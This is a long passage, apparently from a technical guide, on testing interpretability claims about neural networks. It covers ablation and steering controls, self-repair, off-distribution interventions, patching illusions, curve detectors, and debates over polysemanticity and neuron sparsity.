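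### Controls that make a result count

If ablating the contract unit makes the model's leases worse, the cause may be that any edit of that size damages the model. The basic control is to make the same kind of edit to comparable units. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used this control to test 26 latents associated with a model correcting itself while being steered off topic. Ablating them reduced self-correction from 3.8% of answers to 2.8%. With the same prompts and random seeds, ablating three sets of 26 random latents that fired about as often and as strongly gave a rate of 4.2%, slightly above the rate without ablation.

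That pattern supports a specific effect, but detecting small differences in rare behaviours takes large samples. A fall from 3.8% to 2.8% would be only about 1.2 standard errors with 1,000 independent answers in each condition, and about four with 10,000.

For steering, the usual control is a random direction of equal length. This may be a poor match, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the directions in which activations normally vary. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises the concern that such an edit could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the feature. The researchers therefore added a second control for each latent, using the output directions of 20 other latents from the same SAE. They changed the same tokens and gave every edit the length

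m = |activation of the tested latent × its output direction|

times a common dose. If the tested latent has an activation of 3 on a token and its direction has length 1, every control edit on that token also has length 3 times the dose. If the tested latent has a larger effect than all 20 controls, the p-value is 1/21, by the same calculation as for random networks.

Comparing a latent only with random directions can also make its effect look special when many other latents would have the same effect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), steering along feature directions damaged three models' performance on unrelated tasks, while random directions that distorted the activations equally did not. It is safer to compare the latent with both random directions and other latents.

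Researchers should also test several steering strengths. The same study found latents that seemed, from their top-activating examples, to represent an AI's disclaimers about itself. Steering switched the style of the text to a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another, which a test at a single strength could have missed. Che and Li's "unknown entity" latent raised the rate of declined answers by 12 points at a very high strength, but by only 1.5 points at a high value that occurs naturally, a change compatible with zero. The strengths tested should therefore include values that the unit reaches on ordinary text, since extreme values may cause behavior that would never otherwise occur.

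Before reading the steered text, researchers should write down a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as "'shall' will become more likely relative to 'will'". If they name the effect afterwards, they can find a meaning even for some random directions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) steered a model with both random directions and selected latents. Depending on the layer, 69% to 85% of the random directions had no consistent effect, compared with 21% to 26% of the latents, but some random directions produced recognisable themes, such as "burdens" and "simplification".

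The prompts and doses used to choose a unit can't also be used to test it. If a researcher tries ten doses and reports the best one, chance will exaggerate the effect, just as it exaggerates the score of the best unit in a scan. Che and Li fixed their features, edits and measures on one set of data before running the final test on another. They also applied the method to a direction already known to control refusals, and setting that direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points. Without such a positive control, a null result might only mean that the test was too weak to detect an effect.

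Finally, the researcher has to measure what else the ablation changed. Suppose ablating the contract unit lowers the probability of "shall" in leases by ten points. If it lowers the probability of "flour" in recipes by as much, the effect is not limited to contracts. The evidence supports calling the unit a causal feature for contracts if the drop for "shall" is well outside the range of the matched controls, while any changes in recipes, arithmetic questions and general fluency stay within it.

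## How causal tests can give wrong answers

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two activations, a and b, and both are 1 on some input. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. A researcher who ablates only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the output.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination: several causes are present, and each would be enough alone. The paper separates it from underspecification, where many explanations fit because researchers allow too many kinds of explanation. Restricting the kinds of explanation reduces underspecification, but overdetermination requires further interventions, such as ablating a and b together.

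### Components that make up for a loss

Ablating a component of a language model can understate its contribution, because another component may contribute little until the first is gone. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared how much each attention layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer with how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. The fall should have been at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation can also disrupt later layers, but it was often much smaller. Later layers had changed their contributions, and around the middle of the network these changes restored about 70% of the loss. If a layer there added 10 to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 3.

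Later layers compensated for the removed layer in two ways. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. Some late layers of neurons, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also pushed it down less once the layer that had raised it was gone. Chinchilla 7B showed this compensation even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

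*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three changed the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads took over. Ablating these backups together with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

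### Finding what to ablate together

Testing every pair among 131,000 latents would take about 8.6 billion joint ablations. Gong and colleagues therefore start from a set of components already known to matter and look for others that become more important once that set is gone:

growth = (size of a component's effect with the known set removed) − (size of its effect in the intact network)

In the opening example, ablating b has no effect while a is intact but lowers the output by 1 once a is zero, so b's growth is 1. A unit with no influence on the output has a growth of 0, because ablating it has no effect in either case.

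Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by growth. The ranking separated the 8 backups from the other 133 candidates with an ROC-AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. Because so few candidates were backups, the top of the ranking still included heads that were not. As a control, the researchers removed other sets of three heads at similar depths whose loss did similar damage. The ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers and not to damage in general. In another test, they removed the name movers but held the heads selected by the ranking at their original outputs. The model's preference for the right name then fell sharply, as it should if those heads had been compensating.

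Ablating one unit and then testing another can still miss redundancy among three or more units. If the output were the largest of three equal activations, ablating any two would leave it unchanged, because the third would have the same value. Finding no effect from ablating one unit, or even a pair, is therefore only weak evidence that a unit is unimportant.

### Repair, or a brake coming off?

Ablating a unit can lower a logit by less than the unit's direct contribution even when no backup has switched on. Suppose one unit adds 10 to a logit and a later unit always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. The first unit's net effect is 6, so ablating it lowers the logit by 6 instead of 10. The 4-point difference could be mistaken for a backup compensating for the ablation, even though the later unit followed the same rule throughout.

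In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most self-repair is of this kind. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They then changed those neurons' activations in steps between their value on a true statement and their value on a matching false one. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump, while a unit that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion to the change.

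Of the 81 later units and directions the researchers tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three steps also predicted the responses at steps in between fairly well. These results cover one task, and the researchers had chosen units whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As ten retrieval heads were removed one by one, other heads' suppression of the answer fell towards zero, while backup heads contributed more.

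Ahmad and colleagues' scale also exposes a problem with zero ablation. It places the neuron's value on the current statement at +1, its value on the matching opposite statement at −1, and the midpoint at 0. A replacement value v then has the position

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two natural activations, and Δ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on the current one.

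Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 5, so each activation is 1 away from it. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is 5 below the midpoint, on the same side as the false statement. On the true statement, the researcher meant to delete the signal but has inserted a signal for "false" five times as strong as the natural one. On the false statement, the same ablation makes the existing signal five times as strong. Setting the activation to 5 would remove the distinction in both cases. Replacing it with a corpus average comes close to this only if the average is near the midpoint for that pair.

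### Activations that no input produces

An activation outside its natural range can also trigger later units that are normally inactive. The output may then change as predicted, but through a route that the network never uses on real inputs.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with a small network in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. The network computes three ReLU units from four numbers and outputs class A if the units' activations add up to more than zero. The third unit fires only when the first two numbers add up to more than the last two, which never happens on the natural inputs. The researchers added the difference between the average class-A and class-B activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B input.

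| Four numbers | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the shift: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the shift: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes both answers to A. On the first input, the change depends entirely on unit 3, but on the second it happens through unit 1, which also fires on a real class-A input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as successes.

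Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited activation to the nearest point between natural ones and checking whether the effect survives. In this example, the effect disappears for both inputs, including the one that worked through unit 1. The nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class-A inputs, and the network doesn't classify that average as A either. An average of natural activations can therefore be unnatural, so an effect that disappears in this check may still be real.

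Causal tests often put a model into unnatural states. Grant and colleagues tested three standard methods: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching a learned direction. All three produced activations whose distribution differed measurably from the natural one. Patching can produce an unnatural state even when each value is natural on its own. For example, if a pair of activations is never more than 1 from the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but patching the first value of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin.

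Some of these departures are harmless, for instance when no later layer uses the direction that changed. Others matter if the researcher claims that the model normally uses the unit, but not if the aim is just to steer the model.

### Checking the size of an edit

Researchers can keep an edit within the values that a unit reaches on ordinary text, as with steering, but this checks only that one unit. They can also measure how far the edit puts the whole list of activations from the nearest natural one. This second check worked badly in a direct test, although it seems stronger because it covers combinations of values.

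In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "he" and "she", or between a singular and a plural verb. The pathways had no effect on any of the benchmark prompts, but could respond when an edit pushed the network outside its usual range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to find which edits had succeeded only because of them.

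On the pronoun task, false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than real successes were. Distance to the nearest natural activation separated the two with an ROC-AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while a real success often takes a larger edit. A small edit therefore does not guarantee that the mechanism is natural.

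A test on later layers did better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, and calculated

dependence = (preference for the answer − preference with the limits in place) / typical natural preference

where preference is the difference between the two answers' logits. If an edit produces a preference of 5, the limits reduce it to 1 and the typical preference is 4, then dependence is 1. The ROC-AUC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Limiting combinations as well helped in several cases but not in all.

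In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions had a dependence above 1. This suggests that few of them were false successes caused by forcing neurons out of range. It is much weaker evidence against false successes caused by unnatural combinations, because the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the false successes from out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those from unnatural combinations.

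### The patching illusion

The risk is greater when a computer searches for the direction to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching it changes the output as intended. Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task in models whose planted pathways drove neurons out of range. In 81% to 100% of the successful cases, the effect came mostly from those pathways.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how such a search can mislead. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first encodes the concept, with 1 for contracts and −1 for recipes, but connects to nothing. The second is always 0, and the output equals it. So the output is 0 on every input, and the concept has no influence on it.

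Now patch from a contract, (1, 0), into a recipe, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The two activations along this direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1), and the result is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Patching along the diagonal raises the output from 0 to 1. This misleadingly suggests that the diagonal carries the concept to the output, when in fact the inputs differ in the first coordinate and the change in output comes from the second. Patching both coordinates in full gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Patching the second coordinate alone also does nothing, because its value is 0 on both inputs.

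Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They looked for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first, and patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that the average preference is gone.

| Patch | Neurons in layer 8 | Running total after layer 8 |
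|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the running total, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on the output. The direction DAS found among the neurons relied on those dimensions, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the running total kept nearly all its effect in the same checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the running total because every earlier component's contribution at that token must pass through it.

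### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Natural activations usually vary partly in directions that don't affect later layers, so even a good direction can have a disconnected part. They consider such cases ordinary for representations spread over many neurons.

Wu and colleagues support this with a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. For an input x, its three units have activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Both groups treat the third unit as the one that carries the signal. Patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2), the same patch raised the output only to 1.8, so the good direction would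 count as an illusion by that test.

This result, however, depends on whether the shortened direction is rescaled to length 1. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length 1, but Wu and colleagues did not rescale the shortened direction. Rescaling it gives an output of 5, so the good direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because only one direction in that network affects the output and patching along it always transfers the whole output. This network therefore can't show whether the test works. In the two-coordinate example, the test gives the right answer with or without rescaling.

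Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 too weak. The patch among the layer-8 neurons changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. They point out that halving a preference can mean very little, such as a probability falling from 50.5% to 50.25%. That is true in general, but GPT-2 typically preferred the right name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the log odds by 46.7% would leave roughly 6 to 1, so the patch had a substantial effect even though it rarely changed the answer.

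The two groups agree on the algebra and expect such directions to be common, but they disagree about what a successful patch is evidence of. Makelov and colleagues think a layer that contributes nothing as a whole probably contains no working representation of the concept, especially since they found an effective direction even after giving the layer random weights. They concede that the layer might instead contain two real signals that cancel out. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure.

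The patch establishes that changing a direction can change the answer, but Makelov and colleagues have the better argument about whether the network uses that direction on ordinary inputs. The two-coordinate network gives the same output for contracts and recipes, so the concept doesn't affect the output, whether one describes the layer as unused or as carrying two signals that cancel.

Liu and Chen's results are some evidence of how often these illusions occur in real models, but do not settle the question. They barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal and checked whether it still succeeded. In Pythia-6.9B, with the fewest directions barred, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of the 2,232 successes depended on neurons outside their natural range. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' view that the signal is spread over many directions.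 In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of such successes on the verb task depended on out-of-range neurons. But Liu and Chen made all these edits to the running total, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Reporting only an edit's average effect can mislead, even when the edit has the right size and direction. Suppose steering raises the logit of the intended answer by 3 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 30%. The average effect is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5, which looks like a moderate success even though steering has the opposite of the intended effect on nearly a third of the prompts.

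*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note from 2024, describes steering a model on questions about whether it believes in gun rights. The average result rose smoothly as the steering increased, but on a significant fraction of the questions the effect went the wrong way. The note also mentions an SAE latent that seemed important for the task with Mary and John, but its activations showed that it was involved in only one of the two possible name orders.

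The note recommends reporting the variance of the effect along with its average. A large variance could just mean that a helpful effect differs in strength across inputs, so the share of inputs on which the effect has the wrong sign is also useful. Researchers can count these inputs directly when they measure a logit, because repeating the same edit on the same prompt gives essentially the same result. If they measure generated text, they need several samples per prompt to tell a reversed effect from random variation.

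According to the note, when researchers look for a property that separates the prompts where steering works from the others, that search is another form of multiple testing.

### One latent, many effects

A latent's effect can also differ between contexts without reversing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's output across the whole vocabulary. They measured each change against a run that used the complete SAE reconstruction, so that reconstruction errors would not count as effects of the latent. They tested three SAE designs, each with about 65,000 latents.

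Few latents had the same effect everywhere. The researchers distinguish latents tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in, from latents that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The effects of the fixed-information latents more often followed a regular pattern, though usually one that combined several directions. The effects of the operation latents were mostly scattered, which makes sense because the word to copy changes from prompt to prompt.

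Suppose a copying latent raises the logit of the correct word by 2 in each of a hundred prompts, and every prompt has a different correct word. The average change for any one of those words is only 0.02, so a researcher who averages token by token would find almost no effect. Measuring the logit of whichever word is correct in each prompt gives the true effect, 2. The researcher therefore has to predict the operation the latent performs rather than a fixed list of words it promotes.

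Part of the difference between the groups may come from how the researchers chose the latents. They selected the latents for factual information with a method that looks for effects on the answer, but chose the copying and rule-following latents mainly by when they were active. They also had thousands of latents for facts, but only 4 to 78 for each of the other tasks. Still, latents with one consistent effect were scarce in all three SAE designs, so a latent with a clear label and a real effect can be a poor tool for steering.

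### Matching that can fit any network

Researchers can also test a whole hypothesis by matching a network to a simple algorithm. For example, the algorithm might first classify a text as a contract or not, then output "shall" or "will". An alignment map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. The researcher changes a variable, translates the result into activations, and checks whether the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. The share of tests in which the outputs agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

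*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an alignment map of unlimited complexity can always achieve a perfect match. Suppose every passage produces different activations in the network. The map can then work like a lookup table that uses a passage's activations to find whether it is a contract. When the researcher changes "contract" to "not a contract", the map returns activations that make the network produce "will". The match is perfect even if the network has no representation of contracts, because the map does the classification itself. In experiments, flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

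Requiring the map to be linear, so that it can only form weighted sums of activations, avoids the problem. But this restriction assumes that the network represents its concepts linearly, so researchers who use it will miss any concept the network represents another way. The paper describes a dilemma, because a flexible map can find such concepts but can also match an algorithm that the network doesn't implement.

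Linear searches need safeguards too. Makelov and colleagues reported a second case of the illusion in which they used DAS to change facts a model recalls, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it might only return the other prompt's answer. Training on many facts and testing on different ones would rule that out, and running the same search on a network with random weights would measure how much accuracy the search can produce by itself. Neither safeguard rules out a hidden pathway that also works on new examples. The directions that exploited Liu and Chen's planted pathways were all linear.

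## What makes a causal feature part of a mechanism

Suppose the "legal contracts" unit has passed the causal tests, and ablating it makes the model less likely to continue a lease with "shall". The unit could still work in at least two ways. It might feed directly into a neuron that raises the probability of "shall", or it might reach that neuron only through a second neuron that responds to defined terms such as "the Lessee". Ablating the contract unit would stop the signal in either case, so the ablation result can't distinguish between them.

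An account of a mechanism has to state what drives the unit and what takes input from it, and also predict the result of a change that nobody has tried yet. One such change is to cut a single connection while leaving the contract unit on. Suppose the "shall" neuron's total input on a lease is 5, and the first account attributes 4 of this to the direct connection. Cutting that connection should then lower the input to 1. If the second account is right, the input should stay near 5 until the researcher cuts the route through the defined-terms neuron.

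### Reading connections from the weights

Neurons in different layers of a transformer connect through the running total. To find how strongly one neuron feeds another, a researcher multiplies each entry of the first neuron's output direction by the matching entry of the second neuron's input weights and adds up the products. For example, an output direction of (0.8, 0.6) and input weights of (0.5, 0.2) give a strength of 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52. This calculation uses only the weights, so the researcher doesn't need to run the network on any text.

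The running total has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons, and as a result many unrelated pairs have a non-zero connection strength. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, warn that a large weight can connect two components that never interact on real text, which wrongly suggests a role that neither has. They use the term "interference weights" for weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their team had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features never fired together. A strong connection from the contract unit to a neuron for baking therefore means little if no text activates both.

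Researchers can use a neuron's weights to form a hypothesis about what drives it, then test that hypothesis on text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) did this for first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small. An attention head's effect is hard to read from the weights because the share of attention it gives each earlier token depends on all the other tokens. For heads that behave stably, the researchers estimated this dependence from one sample of text. They could then approximate the combined effect of several heads as a sum of fixed contributions, one for each word.

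One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Suppose "colour" contributes 0.3 to such a neuron's input, "favourite" 0.2 and "color" −0.4. A text with the first two words should raise the input by 0.5, and changing "colour" to "color" should lower it by 0.7. The method does not require the neuron to have fired on the sample text, so it can find neurons that a small corpus scan would miss.

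### Curve detectors

The best historical example of a well-supported mechanism comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google published in 2014. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Olah and colleagues studied a family of its neurons that respond to curved lines, each at its own orientation. They collected seven kinds of evidence across this and related articles.

| Evidence | What it contributes |
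|---|---|
| Images that a computer adjusts to maximise the neuron's activation | Curves appear even though nobody chose a photograph that contained them |
| Photographs from the whole range of activations | Weaker firings would reveal a common second function |
| Drawn curves | Orientation and curvature vary while everything else stays the same |
| Rotated images | As one detector's activation falls, that of a neighbour in the family rises |
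| Incoming weights | Earlier line and curve detectors excite the neuron when they match parts of its preferred curve |
| Outgoing weights | Later neurons combine curves into circles and more complex shapes |
| Weights set by hand | The explanation is detailed enough to rebuild the neuron |

The first four kinds of evidence mainly concern when the neurons fire. The incoming weights show what drives the neurons, and the outgoing weights show what takes input from them. The researchers could compare both with the behaviour they had already measured. If a neuron responded to curves but its input came mostly from colour detectors, something in the explanation would be wrong.

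For the last test, the researchers set the weights of artificial curve detectors from their own description of the algorithm, instead of training them. The artificial neurons responded to curves in much the same way as the trained ones. This is a hard test for an explanation, because a missing step would usually make the neurons behave differently. Copying the trained weights would be a much easier test, because the copy would work whether or not the researchers understood it. By itself, matching the trained neurons' responses shows only that the algorithm can detect curves. The evidence that the trained network uses a similar algorithm comes from its weights.

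*Curve Detectors* also claims that the neurons have no meaningful second function. The researchers classified photographs at different activation levels and found that weak activations came from things like edges and angles, which are a natural extension of curve detection. They conclude that any second function must be rare, but how rare depends on the number of photographs they classified. If 300 randomly chosen firings include no exceptions, for example, their true rate is probably below 1%, but a function behind one firing in a thousand could easily go unnoticed.

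Curves are unusually convenient to test because researchers can draw them at any angle and know in advance how neighbouring detectors should respond. Text, such as a contract, has no equivalent of rotation. However, the tests on weights and the idea of rebuilding a unit from its explanation do carry over to language models.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Researchers studying InceptionV1 also found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and seemed to have no single function. The usual interpretation, stated in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, was that cats and cars share no underlying feature and that the neuron happened to acquire two unrelated ones. The neuron became a standard example of polysemanticity, and many researchers took such neurons as evidence of superposition.

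In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued that this was a misreading. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

If this account is right, the neuron should respond to a V on its own, such as a half-open book seen from the end, and respond much less to cats and cars when the V is hidden. A list of top-activating photographs cannot test these predictions. The account also has to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs. Even if a V shape activates the neuron, later neurons might use its output to detect cats in some images and cars in others, so its outgoing connections matter too.

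Showing that the neuron has one function would not refute superposition in general. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, which requires more concepts than neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and two concepts. Cats activate both neurons equally, and cars activate only the first. The first neuron is polysemantic, but a later layer can identify cars by subtracting the second activation from the first.

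Cammarata has a more direct argument against superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They interpreted this as storing the car in a combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron takes input from that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the right form. The original explanation failed on the output side because it described what drove the dog neurons but assumed that something used the result.

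Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1. Ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of interpretable last-layer neurons from almost none to 99–100%, with no change in model size or training data. The result held over a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for each kind. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine unrelated concepts, the smallest networks should have had the most mixed neurons, but nearly all of their last-layer neurons were interpretable too. These results are fairly strong evidence that a shortage of neurons does not explain mixed neurons in this family of image models, although they depend on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as interpretable.

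### Is almost every neuron in a language model clean?

Cammarata makes a similar case for language models. Neurons in such models can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, and each sign is called a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Three years earlier, OpenAI's automated labelling project had found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

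Much of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new, related functions as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. The training record supports a connection between them, because the neuron learned to detect "diy" in between.

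The 90% figure is less certain. Cammarata says it varies with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing. People can also find a connection between almost any two subjects after seeing both. One control would be to mix examples from different neurons into sets, hide where they came from, and ask the same auditor which sets reflect a single job. The 90% would mean much less if the auditor found a single job in half of the mixed sets than if the auditor found one in 5%.

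*Media Monitor* reports that critics quoted by MIT Technology Review object to the essay's larger conclusions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

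Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be roughly right. A neuron can have one function even if nobody knows how the network computes its activation or how later layers use it. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and labelling every neuron correctly would not show which pairs matter for a given behaviour.

### Removing the weakest activations

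In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published more technical evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its neurons belong to groups called experts, and a router chooses a few groups for each token. In each layer, the chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%.

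The result shows that the model's output on any one token depends mostly on a small share of its neurons. This makes mechanisms easier to trace, since a researcher can begin with 320 neurons per layer instead of 4,096. But each of those neurons could still have several unrelated functions, so sparsity alone is no evidence that a neuron's label is correct.

A 2.9% rise in loss can also be more serious than it sounds. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.7 because text is partly unpredictable. A 2.9% rise is then 0.058, nearly a fifth of the 0.3 gap between the two models. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, similarly argues that an SAE could capture only 10% or 50% of a model's features and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage by how much less training compute would have produced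 an equally poor model. By that measure, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth of the compute.

This problem may be worse in larger models. Bushnaq suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might change its output less than doing the same to GPT-2, because the remaining 5% could still handle many common predictions. A small average rise in loss can therefore hide damage to rare abilities. To test whether weak activations matter for contracts, a researcher should measure how much worse the model performs on contracts without them.

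Tigges and colleagues tested sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

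| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Even in Goodfire's own model, the share depends on which neurons are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If we include its neurons, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%. These figures still support sparsity, but a full explanation of one prediction by a large model might have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons, which is closer to Hilton's view of how much work remains.

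inneratom-ai also checked how selective expert neurons are, meaning how few distinct tokens cause their strongest activations. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the same tokens, so much of the selectivity in those models came from the sorting. This may not hold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

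### Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit

Tigges and colleagues come closest to an account of mechanisms when they examine what each firing of a neuron does. They traced how earlier neurons drove each firing and how it affected later neurons, then grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the great majority of the neuron's causal effect. One neuron had a mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

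Suppose a unit fires on both leases and knitting patterns, so it looks polysemantic when its examples are grouped by subject. If neurons for numbered items drive it in both kinds of text, and it always feeds a neuron that predicts the next number, it has one mode, and "numbered instructions" is a better label than "legal contracts". It has two modes if "party" neurons drive it in leases, where it feeds "shall" neurons, and "row" neurons drive it in knitting patterns, where it feeds "repeat" neurons. Grouping firings by their connections can therefore correct a label that looked right in the top-activating examples, or find a shared function where the examples seemed unrelated.

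The number of modes depends on how similar two sets of connections must be to count as the same mode. A lenient rule would find one mode for almost any unit. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline, which is the right kind of control because if random directions had as few modes as neurons, the result would reflect the grouping method or the layer as a whole.

### How much weak firings contribute

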